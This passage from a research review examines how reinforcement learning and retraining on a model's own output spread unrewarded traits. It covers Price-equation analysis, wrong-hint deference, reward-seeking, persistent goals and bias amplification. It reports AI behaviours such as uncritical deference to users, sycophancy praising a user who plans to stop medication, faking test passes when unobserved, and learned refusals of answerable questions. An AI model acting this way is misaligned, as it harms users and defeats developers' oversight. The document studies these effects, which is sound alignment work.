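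"Lasting" here means several hundred to about 1,500 updates. The run on older AIME problems stopped at about the point where the same model had started to fail on DAPO, so it provides little evidence of what would have happened later.

The size of a gain is also a poor measure of how much the model learned from its own votes. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 72.4% on the competition problems of MATH-500 but only 27.8% on the much easier GSM8K. It could evidently do the arithmetic, so much of the low GSM8K score probably came from how it presented or finished its answers. Training on MATH raised that score to 87.3% with true answers, 89.8% with majority votes and 87.2% with a reward for low entropy. Rahman and colleagues also note earlier findings that random or incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as true ones. On the harder AMC problems, where the model needed more than a better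 way of answering, training on DAPO with true answers scored at least seven points higher than training with any self-made reward.

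## Theory and experiments on traits that spread without being rewarded

An outside check that never made a mistake would prevent the collapses in the previous section, because a model could no longer raise its reward by agreeing with itself. But the check would still let through habits it doesn't measure, such as deleting a user's file without asking.

Suppose a coding agent accepts the user's own diagnosis of a bug, without checking it, in half of its runs. Users are often right, so these runs pass the tests 60% of the time, while the other runs pass 40% of the time. Out of 100 runs, 30 with the trait and 20 without it pass. If the developer trains only on those 50, the trait appears in 60% of the training data. Assume that the retrained model reproduces its training data exactly and that the two success rates stay the same. A share $p$ of runs with the trait then becomes

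$$p' = \frac{0.6\,p}{0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p)}.$$

| Round | Runs with the trait | Runs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 69% | 54% |
| 3 | 77% | 55% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% |

The agent has almost stopped checking what users tell it, but the developer sees only progress because every program in the training data works and the success rate keeps rising.

Both assumptions are strong. Fine-tuning usually moves a model only part of the way towards its training data, which slows the spread of the trait without changing its direction. The success rates can also change. If the agent becomes better at diagnosing bugs than its users, runs without the trait will pass more often than runs with it, and the same filter will make the trait rarer. The next section covers whether traits grow over many rounds in practice.

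A trait can spread even if it doesn't help the agent pass. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent passes 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones whether or not it shows the trait. If it shows the trait in 80% of easy runs and 20% of hard runs, the trait appears in half of all runs but in 74% of those that pass. A model that learns the trait as a general habit will show it more often on hard tasks too. GRPO avoids this problem because it compares attempts at the same task. Limiting the number of runs kept per question, as *Zephyrus-R1* does, reduces it.

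### The Price equation

Animal breeders have long known that traits can spread without being selected for. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats and floppy ears. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses this example and shows that the Price equation describes the same process in language models. George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe how a trait's average value changes between generations.

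Let $s_t(x,a)$ be a score for how strongly the output $a$ to a prompt $x$ shows the trait at training step $t$. It could be 1 if the agent accepts the user's diagnosis and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level $T_t$ is the average score over the outputs of the model at that step. An update makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, and

$$\omega_t(x,a) = \frac{\Pr_{t+1}(x,a)}{\Pr_t(x,a)}$$

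is the factor by which the probability of each one changes. If the updated model produces nothing that was impossible before, the average of $\omega_t$ over the old model's outputs is exactly 1, because the new probabilities also add up to 1.

To find the new average of any quantity, we can multiply it by $\omega_t$ and average over the old outputs. With $\Delta s_t$ for any change in the scores themselves, and all averages taken over the old outputs, this gives

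$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta T_t &= \mathbb{E}[\omega_t (s_t + \Delta s_t)] - \mathbb{E}[s_t] \\
&= \big(\mathbb{E}[\omega_t s_t] - \mathbb{E}[\omega_t]\,\mathbb{E}[s_t]\big) + \mathbb{E}[\omega_t \Delta s_t] \\
&= \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega_t \Delta s_t]}_{\text{transmission}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line uses $\mathbb{E}[\omega_t] = 1$. The selection term is positive when the outputs that become more likely tend to have high trait scores. In the first round of the coding example, $\omega_t$ averages 1.2 for runs with the trait and 0.8 for the others. The average of $\omega_t s_t$ is therefore $0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.6$, and subtracting the old trait level of 0.5 leaves 0.1, which is the rise from 50% to 60%.

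The transmission term covers changes in the trait score of the same output. It is zero for any trait that a fixed rule can score from the text alone, because the same text always gets the same score. It can be nonzero when researchers measure a trait from the model's internal activity, because training can change that activity even when the text stays the same.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for every trait and every training method. It lets a developer attribute a change in a trait to particular updates, which makes the covariance a possible warning signal. It doesn't explain why a trait goes along with success, and it can't be used to forecast the next round, because calculating $\omega_t$ requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not target it and its selection term, averaged over the updates, is not zero. That definition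 also covers good habits, such as writing out each step of a calculation when the reward depends only on the final answer.

They first tested the equation in a simulation they could calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Each action had a hidden quality that determined how likely it was to earn a reward. The trait was correlated with this quality but did not itself affect the reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. It couldn't spread when no action had it at the start.

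### Learning to follow wrong hints

In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on arithmetic questions with four options. Except in a control group, each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D" for a question asking for $(36+22)\times 6$. Hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 for anything else, regardless of the hint. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question.

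To measure deference, they gave the model 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints, tested separately. For example, if the right answer was D and the hints were A and B, they took how often the model chose A when the hint was A and subtracted how often it chose A when the hint was B. A model that ignores hints scores 0, even if it guesses or always picks the same letter, and a model that always copies them scores 1.

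When at least half of the training hints were correct, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the test. When only 10% or 25% were correct, or there were no hints, the effect of changing the hint stayed close to zero. The Price equation's estimates of the changes, based on sampled responses, were within 0.033 of the measured changes in every condition.

Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, which explains where the effect begins. A model that can only guess doubles its reward by copying a hint that is right half the time, but gains nothing by copying one that is right a quarter of the time. If the hint is right 10% of the time, avoiding the suggested option would raise the model's success rate only to 30%.

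In the 50% condition, the model saw a wrong hint in about half of its training questions and got no reward when it copied one. It kept copying hints because copying still earned more reward on average than its other options. A developer who adds a few cases where the user is wrong may therefore see no improvement. Such cases have to be common enough, or the model good enough at the task, for independent answers to earn more reward than deferring to the user.

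The model's weakness probably matters a great deal. It was limited to 16 tokens per response, too few to work through most of the problems. A model that solves 95% of the questions by itself would lose reward by copying hints that are 90% correct. Stronger agents are at risk on tasks they can't yet do reliably, where a user's opinion, a familiar template or a previous agent's notes may be a better guide than their own reasoning.

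As with the agent that gave refunds, it isn't clear whether the models acquired a belief or an aim. A model trained in the 75% condition could accurately believe that hints in these exercises are usually right, and that belief would lead to the same answers as a general wish to agree with people. All the test questions were arithmetic problems with a suggested answer, so the result establishes a trait in one kind of situation rather than a value.

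Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, though they didn't try it. The developer would first have to notice the trait and find a reliable way to score it. A crude penalty could also do harm. One applied to every answer that matched the hint would punish the model for agreeing with a user who was right.

### Traits inside the model

Some traits may not be visible in the text. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base while it learned to solve grade-school word problems from a reward for correct answers. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns. Of its 32,768 features, they chose the five whose activity correlated most positively with correct answers before training, the five that correlated most negatively, and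 five with almost no correlation.

Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, while the control features ended close to where they started. Most of the change came in the first three to five updates, although accuracy continued to rise afterwards. An audit that begins late in training could therefore miss most of a trait's change. The changes calculated from the Price equation correlated at 0.98 with the measured ones.

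The researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, so that the transmission term would be zero. Real training usually changes every layer, so the direction that represents a concept can rotate, and a fixed measurement may gradually stop tracking it. The researchers did not determine what the 15 features represented. The experiment shows that internal patterns can spread or fade along with correct answers, but it doesn't connect any of them to a motive.

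### When two motives succeed equally often

In the coding example, the trait spread because it raised the success rate. Reinforcement learning can also favour one of two behaviours that succeed equally often. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the outcome, demonstrates this with a small mathematical model. Each behaviour $i$ has an adjustable number $\theta_i$, and its probability $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. If $r_i$ is its average reward and $\bar r$ is the average over all behaviours, training changes the number at the rate

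$$\dot\theta_i = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Two behaviours with the same reward have the same value in the brackets, but the more common one has a larger $p_i$ and so gets a larger push. Suppose one successful behaviour starts at 20% of runs, another with the same reward starts at 10%, and the other 70% of runs fail. Under these equations, by the time failures have fallen to 1%, the first behaviour has reached 92.5% and the second has fallen to 6.5%, so the ratio between them has grown from two to one to about 14 to one.

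With filtering and imitation, by contrast, both behaviours' shares grow by the same factor if every success goes into the training data, so their ratio stays at two to one, apart from chance. The training method can therefore affect which traits survive even if the check, the tasks and the starting model are the same.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for continuous training. Behaviours with less than the highest reward disappear, and among those with the highest reward, the ratio of a more common one to a rarer one always increases. In practice, chance also matters. In Geodesic's simulations, two equally rewarded behaviours that started with equal probabilities often ended with very different ones, especially with small batches and large updates.

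The same mathematics applies to motives, such as aiming to write sound software or aiming to pass tests. If both earn full reward, the one that is more common before training tends to take over. In Geodesic's version of this model, success rates during training were identical whichever motive took over, and the motive made a difference only in situations outside the training tasks.

With a flawed check, the starting point may only delay the outcome. Geodesic also considers a case in which honest work succeeds 80% of the time and a shortcut that fools the check always succeeds. If the shortcut is rare enough at the start, training first strengthens honest work, but with enough further training the shortcut becomes dominant. These results come from models with three behaviours, each represented by a separate number, and Geodesic warns that they do not prove the same effects occur in language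 models.

To watch one set of habits displace another, Barzdukas and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, to answer science questions in one of two roles. "Alice" answers questions labeled A correctly and refuses those labeled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. After this training, the model began about half its answers as Alice and half as Bob.

They then trained it only on A questions, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name. It came to answer as Alice every time. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero because Alice refuses B questions. Training on B questions had the reverse effect. The researchers saw the same pattern in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

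The model still had the ability to answer B questions, but training rewarded it for acting as Alice and not for acting as Bob, so it adopted Alice's refusals along with her correct answers. A developer who tested only on A questions would have seen the model recover almost all of its original skill.

In a more complex version, each question had a year from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 questions fixed the model's performance on those questions, but the model still underperformed on 2026 and 2027 questions. Training on 2026 questions didn't fix its performance on 2027 questions. The researchers deliberately installed these habits, so the experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how often they arise on their own.

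### Whether varied training helps

Developers could train on a wider range of tasks, so that a habit has to succeed in many situations to survive. That should remove habits like Alice's refusals, which would fail as soon as B questions appeared. But it would also favor any habit that works across all the tasks, whether or not the developer intended it.

The argument starts from the behavioural selection model, in which an AI model's behaviour comes from many competing patterns of thought, and a pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes earns reward. As *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) restates it, a highly rewarded behaviour becomes more skilled and also reinforces the motive behind it, at the expense of other motives the model might have acted on. The selection model is incomplete because training can't strengthen a pattern the AI never tries, early accidents may decide which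 patterns it tries, and developers discard whole versions of an AI model after testing them. This account identifies the motives that reward favours, but these may not be the ones an AI model ends up with.

Reward-seeking is a motive that has received particular attention. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means taking actions that earn high reward but that the designers did not intend. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on the answer. Suppose an agent considers writing code that fakes a pass on the tests, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. It seeks reward without hacking, and on that task it behaves exactly as the developer wanted. If it believed that nobody was grading, it would lose this reason not to fake the pass.

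Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed it and tested it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

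Training an agent in more environments may favour general strategies because the agent gets less practice in each one. Suppose a developer divides 100,000 training runs evenly among the environments. With ten environments, the agent practises 10,000 times in each and can learn a separate method for each. With 10,000 environments, it gets ten attempts at each, which may be too few to learn anything specific. A strategy that applies everywhere can still improve with every run in which the agent uses it.

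An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, works through the argument in more detail. It divides an agent's runs into those with reward-seeking reasoning and those without. Each kind has its own skill level in every environment, and improves faster the more the agent uses it. Both the skill and the tendency to use that kind of reasoning carry over to similar environments. If reward-seeking is more skilled on average and carries over at least as well as the other kind, adding environments makes it more likely to win. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

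The conclusion depends heavily on those conditions. *Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that improvement in direct methods doesn't help reward-seeking runs, or vice versa. Readers of the post raised further objections. One was that reasoning about the reward takes effort, so training would do little to favor it if it only works by drawing on ordinary skill in each environment. Another was that a motive tied to a particular kind of task might bring the best methods to mind more quickly. Another reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over widely, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward.

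That last objection applies beyond arithmetic, because trying to do what the user meant is also a strategy that a model can use in every environment. Where the check rewards exactly what the user meant, this motive and reward-seeking earn the same reward, and variety gives neither an advantage unless one is easier to learn or carries over better. The motive that was more common before training may then prevail, as in Geodesic's model. Variety favours reward-seeking more clearly when checks have flaws, because a model that reasons about the grader can find a new flaw in every environment.

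Direct evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one of OpenAI's models from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. OpenAI's model and Olmo 3 differ in far more than how long they trained, and neither study compared varied training with narrow training, so this work leaves the prediction about variety largely untested.

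### Goals that survive later training

If the motives a model starts with can decide which ones training strengthens, then the order of training matters too. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies this with small neural networks that move through mazes. Each maze is an eight-by-eight grid containing an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. The agent sees the maze as an image, earns 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for every other step. The reward is a perfect outside check on whether the agent reached the object.

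They trained 12 agents on one object each, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which produced 96 more, for a total of 108. Each stage lasted three million steps. Afterwards they put every agent into mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen, with 100 attempts at each pair.

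The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers used some of an agent's choices to give every object a score. For 89.7% of the remaining pairs, those scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. So these agents had something close to values in the sense used here, since their preferences held across many situations they hadn't been trained for.

The agent kept its preferences from the first stage through the second, even when the second object had neither the colour nor the shape of the first. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the new feature much less than it would have if the objects had shared nothing. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

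Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which training adjusts a few hidden quantities. They show that training changes these quantities by roughly the minimum needed to meet the new goal. In a simplified version, an agent's interest in an object is the sum of its interest in the colour and its interest in the shape, and training raises both equally until the sum is 1.

| Training so far | Red | Black | Diamond | Cross |
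|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond, then black cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the agent already has half the interest it needs because the cross is red, so training adds only 0.25 for the cross shape. If this agent later meets a green diamond and a green cross, it prefers the diamond, although its most recent training was to reach crosses. If the stages were reversed, it would prefer the cross. Real agents were less symmetrical, generally learning shapes more strongly than colours, and the cross shape most strongly.

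One possible cause is gradient starvation. A neural network learns from the gap between its output and the target, so once one feature has closed most of that gap, the network learns little about other features. With the usual loss for a classifier, the strength of the learning signal is 1 minus the probability the classifier gives to the right class. The signal is 0.5 when the classifier is guessing between two classes and 0.018 when it is 98.2% sure of the right one, about 28 times weaker. Similarly, an agent that already heads for anything red will usually reach a red cross, so its reward varies too little for it to learn much about the shape.

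Another candidate is primacy bias, the name Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues used in 2022 for the tendency of reinforcement-learning agents to fit their earliest experiences so heavily that they learn poorly from later ones. They found that resetting part of the network while keeping the agent's stored experience could restore learning. Primacy bias is a broader problem than gradient starvation because it should make any later goal harder to learn, whether or not an old preference already earns the reward.

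Brown and Young consider their results consistent with both kinds of effect, but the comparison between shared and unshared features favours gradient starvation. Both groups of agents had already completed a full stage of training, so a general loss of the ability to learn should have affected them similarly. Instead, the agents learned the new feature less well when the old one still worked.

Neither explanation may be needed to account for the survival of old goals. An agent that still prefers diamonds loses no reward in a maze that contains only a black cross, so the second stage does not penalize this preference. If the maze also contained a diamond, the agent would lose 0.1 for every step of a detour to reach it. If this is the main reason old goals survive, developers can weaken an unwanted preference by training in situations where acting on it lowers the reward, provided they know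 which preference to look for.

The mazes are useful because their reward is exact and the researchers could change the training history one feature at a time, which is nearly impossible with a large language model. The experiments show that two agents can succeed at the same final task and still pursue different goals because of what they learned before it. They don't measure how strong the effect is in a language model. These agents started with random weights and learned one or two goals, whereas a language model has absorbed an enormous range of human aims from text before reinforcement learning begins. Those aims could support an early habit or compete with it. A language model's later training also covers many more situations, some of which may penalise an old habit.

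Geodesic proposes an experiment that would come closer. Researchers would teach a language model a harmless habit, such as calling software bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, and then train it with a reward that ignores the habit. They could vary how often the habit appears at the start and measure how this affects whether it survives.

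## Multi-generation experiments: whether a trait grows when a model is retrained on its own output

In the coding example of the previous section, deference to users spread because it helped runs pass the tests. A trait might also grow without helping, simply because each new model learns from text written by an older model that had the trait. The main theoretical reason to expect this comes from cognitive science research on how languages change as people learn them from one another.

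### Chains of learners

In iterated learning, a learner observes some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced it, and generates new data for the next learner, who does the same. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) worked out where such chains of learners end up. The learners all start with the same prior, which is how probable they consider each hypothesis before seeing data, and update it by Bayes' rule.

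Suppose a model can be cheerful, with 80% of its replies upbeat, or plain, with 20% upbeat. Each learner starts out 30% sure that its predecessor is cheerful, and then sees two of its replies. If both are upbeat, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.8^2}{0.3\times 0.8^2+0.7\times 0.2^2}=0.87.$$

One upbeat and one plain reply leave the learner's probability that the model is cheerful at 0.30, and two plain replies lower it to 0.03. The learner then takes on one of the two characters, either by sampling according to these probabilities or by always picking the more probable character. A learner that samples becomes cheerful with probability 0.87 after two upbeat replies. The table shows how likely each kind of learner is to be cheerful if the chain starts with a cheerful model.

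| Learner | Learners sample | Learners pick the more probable character |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 66% | 64% |
| 2 | 48% | 42% |
| 3 | 39% | 29% |
| 5 | 32% | 17% |
| Long run | 30% | 10% |

Griffiths and Kalish prove that if learners sample from their posterior, they end up at their prior however much data each one sees, as long as the chain can't get stuck in one hypothesis. If learners instead pick the more probable character, the outcome also depends on the amount of data. In this example, the 70% leaning towards plainness grows to 90%, but if each learner saw only one reply, the leaning would disappear, because the long-run figure would be 50%.

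The theory therefore predicts growth only for traits the learner already favours. A trait added at the start, like the cheerfulness here, should fade. Chazelle and Wang (2016) add in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that a chain eventually loses whatever it passes down unless the training sessions keep getting slightly longer.

These results assume that every learner starts with the same prior. For a language model, this means restarting from the original weights in each round, so the convergence theorem does not cover continual training. Language models are also only roughly Bayesian. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that ignoring this difference can produce a chain that gradually forgets the original data.

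### Growth in acronyms, answer length and political slant

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They proved that if every learner picks its most probable hypothesis, the chain settles on a peak of the prior, and that a filter can steer the chain by ruling out some hypotheses.

Most of their tests changed only the prompt, not the weights. In one, a model read 20 acronyms with their expansions and wrote 20 more, which became the examples for the next round. Language models tend to prefer common words. When four of the first 20 acronyms were common words, about 94% of the acronyms were common words by the end. When the researchers carried only uncommon acronyms into the next round, the share was 25%.

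They also tested a method that does change the weights, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. Llama-2-7B wrote several responses to each prompt, and another model, the judge, picked the most and least helpful to form a pair. Over training, the responses became both more helpful and longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the lengthening. The judge may have favored longer responses from the start, so this experiment doesn't show that repetition alone makes a trait grow.

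In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing repetition alone. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had the model write a synthetic version of every article, trained the next model on those versions, and repeated the process for ten generations. They used a separate classifier to measure the political slant of the text.

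An unbiased model would have written about a third of its articles with a right-leaning slant. GPT-2 wrote 46.8% that way before any fine-tuning and 53.7% after training on the balanced articles. The share then rose to 67.6% by the sixth generation and levelled off. This fits the theory, since retraining amplified a slant the model already had.

The models always wrote the most probable next token. If a model gives "illegal immigrants" a 60% probability and "undocumented immigrants" 40%, it writes "illegal immigrants" every time, and the next model learns from text in which the alternative never appears. The method therefore favoured some outputs over others, even though no one compared outputs or discarded any.

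Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto had identified this difference in 2022 while studying data feedback loops, in which a deployed model's outputs enter the training data of later models. They found that bias stays more stable when a model's outputs resemble samples from its training data, with majority and minority answers in their original proportions. They suggested overfitting as a remedy, because a model that has nearly memorised its data reproduces it more faithfully. When Wang and colleagues tried overfitting, bias grew more slowly in the early generations but not in the later ones, and the text got worse.

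The size of the effect is also uncertain because the generated text was so poor. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on real journalism, but by the tenth generation the text was largely incoherent and full of repeated sentences. Some of the measured slant may come from how the classifier handles repetition.

### Seven seeded traits

The most extensive test found much less growth. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, and Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, concluded that retraining on a model's own output usually behaves like that. They studied seven traits:

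- a mystical, effusive tone, which they call "bliss"
- superstitious optimism, or "lucky"
- hopelessness
- sycophancy, which means flattering users and endorsing whatever they propose
- contempt for humanity
- pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA
- "misalignment", in the form of reckless advice, such as putting a whole bonus into one start-up

To seed a trait, they fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that showed it. The seeded model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and everyday decisions, and its unfiltered answers became the next round's training data. Except when testing continual training, they restarted from the original model in every round, so only the data could carry the trait forward.

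Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each trait from 1 to 100 based on the answers to 12 test questions. Roe and colleagues counted a run as showing growth if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's score. Smaller changes could be noise in the scoring.

In models trained on chat answers, most traits held steady or faded. With enough data, the bliss trait lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing. Traits grew in some runs with little data, but this growth was fragile. The lucky trait grew in Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it faded almost to zero by the sixth round.

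They also repeated the settings that had produced growth, changing only the random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs when they kept the seeded model and reran only the later rounds, but in just one of 170 when they retrained the seeded model too. So a trait can grow repeatedly from one particular seeded model, but a developer could not have predicted this from the settings. Among the runs that kept the seeded model, growth varied widely by trait, with hopelessness growing in 20 of 30 runs and lucky in none of 20.

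The second method trained models on freely written documents, to imitate how AI-generated text enters the training data of future models. Across three traits, 12 of 270 trials showed growth. In Qwen3-32B, the tendency to give reckless advice grew when each round used 30 documents but held steady or faded when each round used 50.

### Preference training with carried-over weights

Traits grew reliably under the third method, DPO. In each round, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, as if users always preferred the newer version. Each round started from the previous round's weights. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the bliss and lucky traits rose strongly under a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Contempt for humanity rose moderately, and reckless advice barely rose.

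When Roe and colleagues used the same kind of pairs but restarted from the original model in every round, the growth mostly disappeared. In the one exception, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, the trait stopped growing after the second round.

A simplified calculation shows how restarting each round from the original model can keep a trait from compounding. Suppose a model shows the trait in 5% of its responses, and each round of preference training multiplies the odds by 2.72. If each round continues from the previous round's weights, the share rises to 13%, 28%, 51%, 74% and then 89% over five rounds. If each round starts again from the original model, the share is 13% after every round.

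DPO includes a form of the KL penalty, but in the continual runs the penalty measured distance from the model at the start of each round. It limited how far the model could move in one round, but not the total distance over many rounds. A penalty measured from the original model would limit that total too.

Carrying weights forward was not enough to make the trait grow. Roe and colleagues also trained one model continually on its own documents, without preference pairs, and found no growth. In the chat experiments, too, carrying weights forward made little difference to hopelessness.

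The mathematics of imitation explains why. Suppose a model trains on unfiltered samples of its own output $y$, each of which it produces with probability $\pi(y)$. Each sample pushes the weights in the direction $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, and the average push is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\sum_y \nabla\pi(y)=\nabla\sum_y \pi(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

When a model is retrained on its own samples, the cheerful ones make it more cheerful and the plain ones make it less so, but these effects cancel on average. The selection term in the Price equation is therefore zero. Preference pairs that compare the latest model's responses with the original's do push the model towards the trait, because the trait is more common in the chosen responses.

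The pushes cancel only on average. If a trait appears in half of a model's outputs, its share of a random sample of 30 outputs is typically off by about nine percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for a sample of 1,000. Such chance differences may explain why nearly all the growth without preference pairs occurred with little data.

Preference data can favour a trait even if nobody likes it. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studied preference data built from a model's own samples. If the model's better responses also tend to contain a bias, such as promoting a brand, raters choose them for their quality. The data record which response raters chose but not why, so training on them reinforces the bias along with the quality. When the biased and unbiased responses were about equally good, the bias did not grow. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between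 bias and quality into their models, so their results show how this can happen but not how often it does.

Preference training can also be a poor way to remove a preference a model already has. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of survey answers typical of American Democrats and Republicans, then tried to make each version neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture of answers worked for all 11. DPO, a preference-training method, left each version close to where it had started when the mixture was balanced, and correcting an extreme preference took a clear majority of answers from the other party. The answers came from surveys of people and not from the models, but the result is relevant to entrenchment because the difficulty of undoing a preference depended on the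 correction method.

### What growth did to the text

When a trait grew without preference pairs, the text usually degenerated. The luckiest models wrote little except strings of emojis, and hopeless ones repeated "I'm sorry" or "I've tried" again and again. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural protection, because people would notice such a model and stop using it.

This protection is incomplete, because in some runs sycophancy grew while the writing stayed fluent. When asked about stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, the models praised the user's courage and never advised against either. A user who wants encouragement might not notice anything wrong.

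Continual preference training also damaged the text less. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. As the trait grew, the models had more plausible ways to continue a sentence, so they were not just repeating a few stock phrases. The number of plausible continuations fell only in the runs where the text broke down. A developer who relies on gibberish as a warning would therefore miss the trait's growth under the method most likely to cause it.

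### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because they fed different kinds of output back into training.

| Experiment | Outputs used for training or prompting | Start of each round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, acronyms | All | Same model, new prompt | Common words usually spread |
| Ren and colleagues, DPO | Best and worst, according to a judge | Previous weights | Answers lengthen |
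| Wang and colleagues, news | The most probable next token each time | Unclear from the main text | Existing slant grows |
| Roe and colleagues, chats and documents | All | Original model | Traits mostly hold or fade |
| Roe and colleagues, documents | All | Previous weights | No growth |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Latest model's preferred to the original's | Previous weights | Reliable growth |
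| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Latest model's preferred to the original's | Original model | Mostly no growth |

The last two rows give the best evidence about the effect of carrying over weights, because they differ only in their starting point. Comparing the continual document runs with the continual DPO runs suggests that training the model to prefer some outputs over others also matters, although the two methods differ in other ways.

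The kind of trait probably matters as well. Wang and colleagues studied a slant that GPT-2 already had, and Ren and colleagues studied a preference for common words that language models generally have. Roe and colleagues mostly added traits that the original models rarely showed. By Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, a chain of sampling learners that restart from the same prior should lose such traits, and Roe and colleagues' results roughly match this prediction. Their experiments do not test whether a model's existing tendencies would grow under the same training.

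It is harder to tell whether model size explains the difference, because no one has run the same experiment on GPT-2 and on the far larger models in Roe and colleagues' study, which had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The number of generations doesn't explain it, since the slant in GPT-2 peaked after six, while some traits in Roe and colleagues' study held steady for 20.

Those experiments were also small compared with commercial training, with at most about a thousand examples per round, and they used single questions instead of long agent runs. They are good evidence that repetition alone seldom makes a trait grow. But an agent's training normally also filters which outputs the model is retrained on, and a filter can push a trait in the same direction each round, unlike plain imitation.

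### Model collapse

Retraining a model on generated text can degrade it even when no trait grows. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in a 2024 *Nature* paper. Rare words, facts and styles disappear first, and later generations produce increasingly uniform or meaningless text.

Sampling accounts for much of the loss. If a model uses an expression in 1% of its documents, a sample of 100 documents will leave it out 37% of the time. A model that learns only from a sample without the expression cannot recover it. Common expressions almost never disappear this way, so sampling mostly removes what is rare.

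Restarting each round from the original weights does not prevent the decline. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten rounds with 50,000 passages each, restarting every time. It measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this score rose to 0.47 over the first three rounds and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a developer who stopped measuring after the third would have concluded that the training was helping.

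Guo and colleagues maintained the score by keeping only the best 70% of passages. A larger model chose them by checking, for example, whether a reader could answer questions from the passage. Keeping a random 70% did not work, so the benefit came from the larger model's choice of passages, not from using less data.

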